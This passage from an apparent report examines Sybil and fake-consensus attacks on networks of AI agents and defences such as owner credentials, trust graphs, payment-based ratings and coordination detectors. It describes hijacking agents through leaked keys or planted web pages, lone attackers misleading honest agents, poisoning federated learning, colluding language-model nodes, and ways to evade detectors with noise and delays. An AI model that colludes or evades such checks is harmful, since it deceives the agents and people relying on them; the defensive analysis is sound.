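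From 25 February, Moltbook required an agent to solve a maths puzzle before its post became visible to everyone. In the following week, posts rose by 160 percent and spam by 87 percent, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused the increase, but they didn't stop the spam. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also describes human operators who bypassed the site's agent verification and posted large volumes of spam. A maths puzzle may keep out a person without an AI model, but solving another one for each new account takes a language model almost no compute.

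A few accounts can also dominate a site without any extra identities. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments over two weeks. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the site intervened. A cap on identities wouldn't have affected these accounts, but a per-account rate limit on posting would have.

### One voice per owner

The sums above are a reason to charge or limit owners instead of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each person at most one root credential and having every agent carry a credential that links it to the person responsible for it. Together, these measures would let other agents see when several identities have the same owner.

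A network could use this link to limit how many agents each person may run, or it could allow any number and limit only their combined influence. The firm with twenty agents could then keep them all, but any that answered the same question would together count as one voice. In the supplier example, the six favourable answers would count as one, leaving the purchasing agent with one yes and four noes. Its odds would be 64 to 1 against the supplier instead of 16 to 1 in favour. Agents with no owner on record would have to count for nothing or all share one voice, because otherwise the supplier would leave its accounts unlinked.

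This rule discards some real evidence, since two agents with one owner may have consulted different sources. A network could count an owner's additional reports if they cite evidence that the receiver can check for itself. Ignoring additional reports that offer only unsupported opinions probably loses little information.

Privacy is a more serious objection. If every message reveals its owner, a supplier can see which companies are asking about it and which ones criticised it. Honest peers may then keep quiet to avoid retaliation, and the purchasing agent won't get the answers it needs.

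Cryptography can reduce this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove a statement, such as "I hold a valid credential", without revealing anything else. The credential can also produce a different fixed pseudonym for each network, and nobody can link an owner's pseudonyms across networks. All of an owner's agents on one network share a pseudonym, so peers can count them as one participant without learning who owns them. But a liar expelled from one network can start afresh on another.

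People can also rent out their credentials or lose them to thieves. If some people will lend theirs for $20, the supplier can rent six identities for $120, however much the scheme cost to build. Proof of personhood then works like a fee set by the people most willing to lend. Penalties for lenders would raise that fee, but a network can impose them only if it detects the loan and can reach the person behind the pseudonym.

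A rule of one credential per person is hard to apply to organisations. A company with 10,000 employees could gain 10,000 credentials by asking them to register its agents under their own names, while a one-person business would have one. The network could instead give each company a single credential, but then anyone able to register several companies could get several credentials. Tracing companies to the people who ultimately own them would be stricter, but it would depend on ownership records that many countries keep poorly or not at all.

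Knowing who owns an agent also reveals little about what program is answering. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an owner can register a harmless agent and replace its code afterwards. The paper proposes a credential that ties together the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity, so that a changed program no longer matches its registration. It measures how much computation the checks need in a prototype, but does not test the whole scheme on a working network. The credential would reveal a change of code, but if an attacker gave six people the same dishonest program to register, all six agents would still pass.

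### Identity schemes in 2026

The technical standards for such credentials already exist, but hardly any of the necessary institutions do. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described the standards for decentralised identifiers and signed digital credentials as mature, but found no widely trusted organisation that issues them to agents. They compare the situation to that of secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. No one has built a similar service for agents or has an obvious mandate or budget to do so.

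Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and one person can control thousands of addresses. A free, automated issuer that worked the same way for agents would stop impersonation, but it would give the supplier six valid credentials as readily as one. To count owners, an issuer must also check whether each applicant already has a credential, and that check is the expensive and intrusive part.

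Individual companies can verify which of their users owns each agent. This was part of Moltbook's appeal to Meta, which agreed to buy the site in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, praised the site for creating "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". About six weeks earlier, Wiz had found that anyone could register agents without limit. Meta already knows a lot about its users, so it could probably make the link to owners more reliable, but a single firm would then decide who may take part and see what their agents do.

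A company's registry covers only the agents on its own platform. Reid and colleagues note that no comparable organization issues credentials for agents that people run on their own computers, and that a commercial platform has no reason to issue them for agents it doesn't control. An open network must therefore either ignore these agents or admit them without knowing who owns them.

Credentials are also hard to withdraw. If an owner's key is stolen, everyone who might rely on the credential has to find out, and a decentralised system has no central authority to tell them. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which works better for agents doing short tasks than for agents that run for months.

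### Stolen voices and single voices

An attacker can avoid a registration fee by renting an identity or taking over an agent that already has one, and raising the fee makes both alternatives more attractive. On Moltbook, hijacking an agent briefly took almost no effort because the site's open database contained every agent's access keys. Wiz found that anyone with these keys could post as any agent, including those with the highest reputation scores. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes how an operator could use such agents to spread a claim until many independent parties seemed to believe it.

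A cap on each owner's influence gives little protection against hijacked agents, because agents hijacked from six companies still count as six voices. The cap does force the supplier to hijack agents from six owners, when one owner's fleet of twenty would otherwise have been enough. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how similar the agents are. If all six companies use the same vulnerable software, one planted web page may be enough to hijack all their agents.

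The price of identities also doesn't affect how much an attacker can do with just one identity. In the group chats of Huang and colleagues, a lone attacker misled almost half of the honest agents and would have needed only one $850 registration.

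## Can a graph of trust keep false identities out?

An attacker who can register identities freely may still struggle to get honest parties to trust those identities. One family of defences relies on this difficulty by representing trust as a graph, in which each identity is a point and each relationship of trust is a line between two points. The attacker can add points and link them to one another freely, because it controls both ends of those links. A link to an honest party, called an attack edge, is harder to get because the honest party has to agree to it. If the attacker has 10,000 accounts but only three attack edges, all the influence of those accounts has to pass through those three links.

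### One long walk

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a protocol that needs no central authority and no map of the whole network. Its links represent strong relationships between people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. Two friends agree on a secret key outside the network, for example by phone, and their computers use it to authenticate messages on that link. If an honest user befriends an attacker, the attacker can create more identities, but they all reach that user through the same key and so share one attack edge.

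The SybilGuard protocol uses random walks, in which a message moves repeatedly from one party to a randomly chosen neighbour, but it makes the random choices in advance. Each party draws up a table that pairs every incoming link with a different outgoing link, so a message that arrives on link 3 might always leave on link 7. A newcomer sends its public key along such a route, which is about 2,000 steps long in a network of a million users, and every party on the route records the key. The member deciding whether to accept the newcomer has its own route, and accepts if the two routes cross and the party at the crossing confirms that it recorded the key.

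Routes from two honest parties are very likely to cross. A Sybil identity's route usually has to pass over an attack edge before it can meet an honest member's route. Because the tables are fixed, two routes that enter an honest party on the same link also leave on the same link, so they merge and never separate. All the routes that come through one attack edge therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. With routes of 2,000 steps, one attack edge admits at most about 2,000 Sybil identities, however many the attacker creates.

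This is a weak limit, since an attacker with 500 attack edges could match a million honest users. The deciding member's own route may also cross an attack edge, after which the attacker controls the rest of it. Yu and colleagues show that the average chance of this is at most

gw / n

where *g* is the number of attack edges, *w* is the length of the route and *n* is the number of honest parties. For a million users and routes of 2,000 steps, 50 attack edges give a chance of at most 10 percent. With 500 attack edges the formula gives 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

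### Many short walks

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the long route with many short ones. In a network with *m* links, each party sends out a number of routes proportional to the square root of *m*. Each route is only about as long as a random walk needs to be before its position barely depends on where it began. A newcomer registers its key only on the last link of each route. A member accepts the newcomer if one of the newcomer's routes ends on the same link as one of the member's.

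The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. Suppose two honest parties each get 1,000 links at random from a total of a million. On average they have 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 link in common, and the chance of at least one match is about 63 percent. With 3,000 links each, they have nine in common on average, and a match is almost certain.

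The same calculation limits the attacker. If each party sends out *r* routes of length *w*, one attack edge lets the attacker register keys on at most *rw* last links. Each of these matches one of the member's *r* links with a probability of about *r*/*m*, so the expected number of matches is

rw × r/m = w × r²/m

Because *r* is proportional to the square root of *m*, the factor *r*²/*m* stays constant as the network grows. The number of Sybil identities accepted through each attack edge therefore grows only as fast as *w*, which is of order log *n* in a well-connected network. In a simulated network of a million users, about 10 Sybil identities were accepted per attack edge. An attacker would have needed nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest users, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard.

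Some of the member's own short routes will still cross attack edges. To limit the damage, the member caps the number of newcomers it accepts through each route. Yu and colleagues proved that every method based on how quickly random walks spread must accept at least a constant number of Sybil identities per attack edge, so SybilLimit is within a factor of log *n* of the best possible. SybilLimit's guarantee covers most honest members, but not the few who are too close to an attack edge.

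### Ranking every account

A company that can see its whole network doesn't need members to exchange keys. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, which is designed for such a company. Staff check a few accounts by hand and give them an initial amount of trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After on the order of log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts, the program divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

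The program must stop early. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five honest accounts and four fake ones, joined by one attack edge. Two of the honest accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend, and the fake ones have between 5 and 18. After more than 50 rounds, every account has about 27 units per friend, so the ranking no longer separates honest accounts from fake ones.

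Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had 11 million users. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, only about 5 percent of the user-reported accounts that staff investigated were fake. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50 percent and then to 10 percent, because fake accounts with many real friends ranked high. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so the share that SybilRank missed is unknown.

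These figures are estimates from samples of 100 accounts in every 50,000. Tuenti suited the method because people could join only by invitation, so each fake account had at least one link, to whoever invited it. The researchers also removed links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends and postponed judgement on very new accounts, which have few friends even when they are real.

### Limiting votes instead of accounts

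A network can limit what false accounts gain without having to identify them. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) calls this "Sybil tolerance", as opposed to "Sybil detection". *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents an example, SumUp, a voting system for websites where users rate content.

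SumUp gives each trust link a capacity, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path to the party collecting the votes. The system counts as many votes as can reach the collector together, which is called the maximum flow. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the voters off from the collector. Removing the attack edges would cut off the Sybil identities, so the number of Sybil votes counted can't exceed the total capacity of those edges.

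Suppose the purchasing agent collects votes on the supplier and has links to two agents, A and B, which don't vote. Four honest agents vote no, and the supplier's six accounts vote yes.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to A | 2 |
| Purchasing agent to B | 3 |
| A to each of two honest voters | 1 |
| B to each of two other honest voters | 1 |
| B to one of the supplier's accounts | 1 |
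| Among the supplier's accounts | Unlimited |

Five votes can get through. All four honest votes have a free path, but the supplier's six votes have to share one unit of capacity between B and the supplier's account, so only one gets through, and adding a thousand accounts would not change that. With one yes and four noes, the purchasing agent calculates odds of 64 to 1 against the supplier. A rule of one voice per owner gives the same odds but requires finding out who owns the accounts.

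If a second attack edge, with capacity 1, linked A to one of the supplier's accounts, only two of three votes could pass through the two units of capacity between A and the purchasing agent. In the worst case, a false vote would displace an honest one, leaving two yeses and three noes, and the odds would fall from 64:1 to 4:1. Widening the link to A would let all the honest votes through, but on a large network wider links can also let more false votes through.

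SumUp deals with this by giving links near the collector more capacity than distant ones. The collector hands out about as many tickets as it expects honest votes. Each party that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links that lead further from the collector. A link's capacity is generally one more than the number of tickets sent over it, so links that tickets don't reach have a capacity of 1. Most attack edges should be far from a randomly chosen collector and carry only one vote each.

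In simulations on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial one, SumUp let through about one false vote per attack edge on average. SybilLimit, adapted to the same task, let through about 30. When fewer than 1 percent of honest users voted, SumUp collected over 90 percent of their votes.

An attack edge next to the collector can let false votes outnumber honest ones. In one simulation, one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, and SumUp counted 800 false votes against at most 400 honest ones. After the collector marked those votes as false, SumUp reduced the capacity of the links that had carried them, and the attacker could get at most 97 votes counted in the next round. A purchasing agent could give the same feedback, but probably only after placing a bad order.

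Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to old votes from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. For about 800 popular stories, it counted fewer than half of the votes. The researchers inspected 30 of these stories and found suspicious signs in half, such as many voters who had registered on the day the story appeared. The other half showed no obvious sign of an attack, so some of the uncounted votes may have come from real users who were poorly connected in the trust graph.

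### Are honest networks well connected?

Prost (2026) explains in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that defences such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest parties are well connected to one another and that few attack edges link them to Sybil identities. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed.

In a well-connected network, a random walk soon becomes equally likely to be on any link, wherever it began. Yu and colleagues tested this in *SybilLimit* on data from two social networks and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. But Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which some social networks needed longer walks than expected. By the formula above, if walks need 100 steps instead of 15, each attack edge admits almost seven times as many Sybil identities. Walks that are too short may not reach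 honest users in distant parts of the network.

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared the existing methods and concluded that all of them work by detecting the local community around a trusted party, meaning a cluster with more links inside it than to the outside. This is a more basic problem, because a community of honest people in another city may, like a community of Sybil identities, have few links to the trusted party's community.

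Cao and colleagues responded by assigning initial trust to accounts in many communities. At Tuenti, they used a standard algorithm to find 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each, and used those that passed as starting points for trust. In simulations with several communities, spreading out the starting points improved SybilRank and the two methods they compared with it. This works for a company that can inspect accounts across its whole network, but an agent on an open network knows only its own contacts and can't easily find honest starting points elsewhere.

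The methods need a trusted starting point because no reputation rule that treats all identities alike can be sybilproof, according to a theorem by Cheng and Friedman that Prost cites.

### How many attack edges can an attacker get?

Fake accounts don't always form a separate cluster. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examines fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. According to Cao and colleagues, this research, first published in 2011, found that the 660,000 fakes it sampled did not form tight groups. Seventy percent of the fakes it detected had no links to any other fake.

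Cao and colleagues answer that SybilRank depends on fakes having few links to real users and is not very sensitive to how fakes link to one another. They also found that fakes at Tuenti did form dense connections. But this answer doesn't help with an account whose only links are to real users. Each of those links is an attack edge, so there is no sparse connection between fakes and real users for a graph method to find. SybilLimit's bound of about 10 identities per attack edge doesn't stop an attacker who has at least one attack edge for every identity.

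Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks*, tested how many attack edges it takes to hide an attack. They used a Facebook network of 63,392 people with 816,886 links and attached an exact copy to represent the Sybil identities. The attacker attempted as many links to honest users as the honest users had among themselves. The researchers then estimated the network's conductance, which measures its narrowest bottleneck by comparing the number of links that leave a group with the total number its members have.

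When honest users accepted 1 percent of the attempted links, estimated conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a drop that a defence could detect. When they accepted 10 percent, it was 0.020, the same as before the attack. That took 81,434 attack edges, a little more than one per honest user. A defence can therefore fail completely even when most of each person's links are genuine.

SybilRank's accuracy also fell as attack edges increased. In a simulation with 10,000 honest Facebook users, 5,000 fakes, and 1,500 attack edges, a random honest user outranked a random fake 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

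An attacker can also choose where to place its links. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat methods based on conductance. Honest people at the edge have few links to the rest of the network, so a group of Sybil identities attached to them presumably looks like another outlying community.

Later methods added other information to the graph. *Íntegro* first predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends and gives their links much less weight in the random walk. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which also uses people's responses to an account's friend requests. It could usually distinguish new fakes from new real users after a few requests. Both methods rely on human caution, because they identify fakes partly by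 which people are likely to accept or reject their requests.

### Trusting one's own neighbourhood

Alvisi and colleagues concluded that defences should stop trying to classify everyone in a network. They proposed that each honest party instead list as many trustworthy parties as it needs, starting with those closest to it. It ranks them using a random walk that returns to its starting point at random intervals, and so spends most of its time nearby. The assumption that honest parties are well connected is more likely to hold within a community than across a whole network, and the amount of computation depends on the length of the list rather than the size of the network.

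This suits the purchasing agent, which needs ten peers to ask about a supplier and doesn't need to know whether a million others are honest. But the agent can't use honest peers outside its neighbourhood, even if one of them is the only agent that has dealt with the supplier. Peers in one neighbourhood may also work in the same trade and read the same reports, so their answers may be less independent than answers from peers further away.

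Cao and colleagues had left such returns out of SybilRank because they give a lot of trust to whatever is near the starting point, including Sybil identities. In their simulations, EigenTrust, an older reputation method that uses them, had error rates at least 20 percent higher than SybilRank's in most attacks. The two proposals suit different users, because a company can spread its starting points over a whole network, but a single agent has only one, and an attack edge beside it does a lot of damage.

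Alvisi and colleagues also found that the most advanced graph defences failed against crude attacks like those on Renren. Methods based on random walks worked again after simple checks removed accounts whose links formed obviously unusual patterns. They warn against building increasingly sophisticated defences that an attacker can easily bypass.

### What is a link between agents worth?

These results all come from networks of people, who have some reason to be selective about their friends. An agent that answers every message and adds each sender to its contacts lets an attacker create an attack edge with a single message. In the Facebook simulation, a 10 percent acceptance rate was enough to hide the attack, and an agent with no reason to refuse would accept nearly every request. The supplier's accounts could soon be as well connected as anyone's. Requiring a long and helpful conversation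 before making a link would add little protection, because a language model can hold thousands of such conversations at once.

A link is more trustworthy if an agent's owner has to vouch for it. For example, one owner might sign a statement that it knows another and has done business with it. Signing takes human attention and puts the signer's reputation at risk, so the link resembles the friendships that SybilGuard assumed. The links should join owners rather than agents. Otherwise, a firm with twenty agents would have twenty sets of links, and an attacker could gain twenty attack edges by deceiving one person.

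Vouching gives less protection against hijacked agents, because they already have genuine links. Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues suggested in *SybilGuard* that each member limit itself to a fixed number of links, such as 30. If the supplier hijacked six agents with 30 links each, it would gain up to 180 attack edges. At SybilLimit's rate of 10 identities per attack edge, it could then add about 1,800 new Sybil identities.

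A trust graph can also use payments as links. Agents can check a payment record without asking anyone to vouch, and an attacker has to spend money to create one. But in markets where agents pay a cent at a time, a payment alone proves very little, so a defence has to consider the amount.

### Ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a defence from the payment records of x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. When an agent requests a service, the server replies with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. The researchers collected records of 66 million payments made over 157 days by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totalled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. All four researchers worked at Circle, a payments company, when they did the research. Circle issues the digital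 dollar used for most of these payments, so it has an interest in the finding that payment records can support a reputation system.

Anduin calculates separate ratings for each buyer, starting from the providers that buyer has already paid. Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a data service and is considering a new provider, and some other buyers have paid both. Anduin follows the payments from the agent to the data service, then to the other buyers, and finally to the new provider. The rating is higher when more money was paid at every step.

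An attacker that owns the new provider can invent buyers and have them pay the provider any amount, losing only the transaction fees because the money comes back. But the invented buyers must also pay the data service, and that money goes to someone else. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed the amount it has paid to providers the agent already uses, however many buyers it invents.

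They tested three ways to calculate the flow. Suppose the agent has paid the data service $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to the data service and $8 to the new provider, and another has paid $1 to each. Ordinary maximum flow gives the new provider a rating of 4, because all the flow has to pass through the agent's own $4. This method often produces ties. If each of the other buyers can use the agent's $4 separately, the rating is 4 + 1 = 5. If they pool two copies of the $4, the buyer who spent more can use most of the total, and the rating is 8.

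The researchers checked the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. They also calculated the cheapest attack that would put a false provider at a given rank on every buyer's list. The table gives the attack's cost as a share of the $41,331 these buyers had spent in total. It compares Anduin with collaborative filtering, which counts how many similar buyers have used a provider.

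| Rating method | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | 11.3% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Separate copies | 20.0% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Pooled copies | 22.8% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Pooled flow predicted purchases about as well as collaborative filtering and made first place about 23 times as expensive to fake. But an attacker doesn't always need first place. If an agent compares the top five providers and chooses the cheapest, a false provider can get onto every buyer's list for $1,661, or 4 percent of what the buyers had spent. Attacking one rich buyer costs proportionally even less. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291. A supplier that could make $5,000 from that buyer would profit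 from the attack.

Even these costs apply only if the attacker doesn't own a provider that the buyer already uses. If the supplier also ran a cheap and reliable data service, the purchasing agent might pay it for months. The supplier's invented buyers could then pay that service too, and their money would return to the supplier. The supplier would lose only the transaction fees, though it would have to run an honest business for a while. An attacker could also take over a provider that the buyer already trusts.

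Without a payment history, a new buyer has no ratings and has to start with a list someone else has approved. The accuracy figures also measure whether Anduin predicted a buyer's next purchase, not whether the purchase was good. A popular provider that does poor work could have an excellent rating even without an attack.

### From counted votes to beliefs

SumUp and Anduin limit numbers that software calculates, but like signatures, they don't stop a false message from persuading a language model that reads it. The software therefore has to apply the limit first and show the purchasing agent only the votes that get through. In the earlier example, those are one yes and four noes.

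A limit on attack edges also doesn't stop honest agents from repeating a false claim. In the group chats of Huang and colleagues, one attacker converted about four of nine honest agents. If all ten agents had then voted through SumUp, a single attack edge would have let in one false vote from the attacker, and the converted agents could have cast about four more through honest links. SumUp would therefore work better on answers collected before any discussion.

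Trust of one kind may also be weak evidence of another. In SybilGuard, a link means that two people trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack, and in Anduin it means that a buyer has paid for a service. The data service may be worth what the purchasing agent has paid it and still have no information about whether the supplier delivers on time.

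## Can timing and coordinated behaviour expose false identities?

A hijacked agent has a real owner and genuine links, so identity checks and trust graphs may both miss it. Its behaviour can still reveal the attack, because attackers tend to use the identities they control together. Six accounts that praise one supplier on the same afternoon look a little suspicious, and they look much more suspicious if they all praised the same five companies last month.

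Networks use timing both to limit activity and to detect false identities. A rate limit caps how many identities someone can register, or how many messages an identity can send, in a given period. It applies to everyone, so the network doesn't have to judge which identities are false. To detect false identities, the network searches past activity for identities that act together more often than separate parties would.

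A limit on messages per identity stops any one identity from flooding a discussion. Moltbook had no such limit at first, and Li notes that one operator could post thousands of times a minute. But if each identity may send ten messages an hour, an attacker with 100 identities may send 1,000. Fake consensus also needs few messages. In Huang and colleagues' group chats, lone attackers succeeded while posting only once per round.

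### Accounts that act in step

Facebook faced a similar problem with Pages, which organisations use to reach their followers. A user can "like" each Page only once, so anyone who sells likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to get, so sellers reuse them for one customer after another. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook ran regularly to find this pattern.

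CopyCatch searches for groups of at least *n* accounts that liked the same *m* Pages, with the group's likes on each Page falling within one short window. Each Page has its own window, so a group that liked one Page in January and another in July still counts. A looser version also includes accounts that match on most of the Pages, say 90 percent.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program starts from a random like. It gathers the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time, finds other Pages that many of them also liked together, and drops the accounts that don't fit the pattern. It repeats these steps several times and can run from thousands of starting points at once.

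This works like a rate limit on the whole group. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but suppose the program flags any 20 accounts that like the same five Pages, with the likes on each Page falling within a week. A seller with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four Pages without being flagged. If the seller fills orders one after another, it can then use at most 19 accounts a week on each further Page, or fewer than three a day. Beutel and colleagues could not rule out cleverer schedules, because finding the best one depends on a then-unsolved problem in graph theory.

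Facebook staff investigated 22 of the groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all 22 involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 used real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions, so checking that each account belonged to a real person would not have exposed them.

CopyCatch suits actions that a user can take only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that users repeat, such as logins and photo uploads. (Cao also led the work on SybilRank.) Their system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions by different accounts if they share a target or an internet address and happen close together, for example within an hour. It then measures how similar two accounts, A and B, were over about a week:

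similarity = matching actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matching actions)

If two accounts each upload ten photos and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups all accounts connected by a chain of links. Facebook then discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because larger groups were more likely to come from attacks.

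In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than 2 million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked samples of the flagged accounts and judged over 99 percent malicious. Where a comparison was possible, Facebook's existing detectors had missed at least three quarters of the accounts. SybilRank placed some of them in the middle or near the top of its ranking, presumably because attackers had taken over accounts with many real friends. These figures don't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

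Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one target without detection, but it is too loose to be useful. With their example settings of one-hour windows and a one-week record, the limit has 50 digits.

### Similar updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their data. Each device, or client, uses its own data to calculate an update to the model and sends it to a central server, which averages the updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how easily Sybil identities can corrupt the model. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, each with examples of a different digit. One false client, using 1s labelled as 7s, made the model misread 36 percent of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised this to 96 percent.

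Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while one attacker's clients all push the model the same way. The server adds up each client's updates over time and compares the totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two totals point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each client's weight starts at

weight = 1 − its highest similarity to any other client

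Two Sybil clients with a similarity of 0.99 therefore get a weight of 0.01 each. An honest client may resemble one of them by accident, say with a similarity of 0.4. FoolsGold multiplies that similarity by 0.4/0.99, because the Sybil client is much more similar to the other Sybil client. This lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.16 and raises its weight from 0.6 to 0.84. The last steps scale the highest weight up to 1 and push very low weights down to 0.

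FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybil clients against ten honest ones. It also kept the attack's success below 1 percent when the honest clients had similar data, so it can tolerate some resemblance among honest parties. But it did worst against a lone attacker, which has no partner to resemble, and in one such test it also wrongly reduced an honest client's influence. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method designed for single attackers.

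An attacker that knows the method can disguise its clients. One client can add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise, so the two updates look different but their sum stays the same. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parts of each update that most affect the model's output. The attacker can also hold back harmful updates until its clients look different enough. An attacker that kept their similarity below 0.01 needed at least ten Sybil clients for each honest client that opposed it, instead of just over one. This requirement is a serious obstacle only if creating identities takes money or effort.

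### Agents that rank each other highly

The network in *Fortytwo* looks for a similar pattern in how its nodes, each running a language model, rank one another's answers. For each pair of nodes, the software calculates

c = rounds in which node A ranked node B in the top half / rounds in which both took part

If A ranked at random among *N* nodes, *c* would average about *N* / (2(*N* − 1)). The network typically sets its threshold *t* at 1.2 times this rate. When *c* is higher, it multiplies the suspected colluder's weight by

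exp(−λ(c − t))

where λ is typically between 10 and 20.

With ten nodes, the rate expected by chance is 10/18, or 0.556, and the threshold is 0.667. Suppose A and B both took part in 40 rounds, and A ranked B in the top half in 36 of them. Then *c* is 0.9. The formula cuts the weight to about 10 percent of its former value if λ is 10, and to less than 1 percent if λ is 20.

The comparison with chance is a weak point, because an honest judge doesn't rank at random. If B gives one of the best answers in 90 percent of rounds, every competent judge will have a *c* near 0.9 for B, and the formula will treat them all as possible colluders. Comparing A's rankings of B with other nodes' rankings of B would be fairer.

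Short records are a further problem because, even if A does rank at random, *c* will exceed the threshold about 17 percent of the time after six rounds and 9 percent of the time after 40. The rate falls below 0.1 percent after about 200 rounds.

*Fortytwo* reports no separate test of the collusion formula. The main experiments used 35 nodes running three open models. In another test, some nodes ranked at random or maliciously, and accuracy stayed above 70 percent when they made up as much as 30 percent of the network. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. The paper also cites simulations in which Sybil attacks never made a profit, but it doesn't describe the set-up. Its authors are building the network as a product, so they have an interest in the results.

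### Honest agents also act together

Real Facebook users rarely like the same set of Pages at the same times, but honest agents have many reasons to act alike. When the purchasing agent asks ten peers about a supplier, all ten answers concern the same target and may arrive within seconds, so SynchroTrap's matching rule would link the honest peers as well as the false ones. Honest agents that run on the same base model also tend to give the same answers and make the same mistakes. Ignoring irrelevant differences, as FoolsGold does, doesn't help, because the most important part of each message is the yes or no, and honest peers ought to agree on that.

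Shared software can also synchronise agents. According to Li, the program behind many Moltbook agents wakes them at fixed intervals of four hours or more to check the site. Agents with the same interval and starting time would act at the same time even if they had different owners.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, searched a month of Moltbook activity for posts on which several agents acted within minutes of one another. About 98 percent of these episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with such an episode had about six times as much early engagement as comparable posts without one. But an interesting post would also attract a burst of comments, and Mukherjee and colleagues stress that coordination is not necessarily malicious. They had no reliable record of which episodes were attacks, so their data can't be used to measure a detector's accuracy.

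Even one agent's timing is hard to interpret. Li takes regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent is running by itself, and irregular gaps as a sign that a person is prompting it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular gaps for 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents. Yet these agents typically acted again within four minutes, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person. Li counted only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments, which may explain part of the difference.

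Extremely fast posting shows that an account is automated, but automation is allowed on a site for agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a prominent Moltbook agent that posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. Moltbook briefly suspended the agent for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI, then reinstated it as verified.

Attackers can also remove the signs that detectors look for. Cao and colleagues suggest that Facebook's attackers acted in step because machines and labour cost money and customers set deadlines. A language model removes much of the labour. The supplier could run its six accounts on different models, have each write its own reply, and add a random delay to each, at little cost. Fake and honest answers must both arrive before the purchasing agent decides, so the deadline doesn't help tell them apart. Colluders in the ten-node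 *Fortytwo* example could rank each other in the top half in two thirds of rounds without penalty, and could choose the rounds that matter to them.

### Late warnings and false alarms

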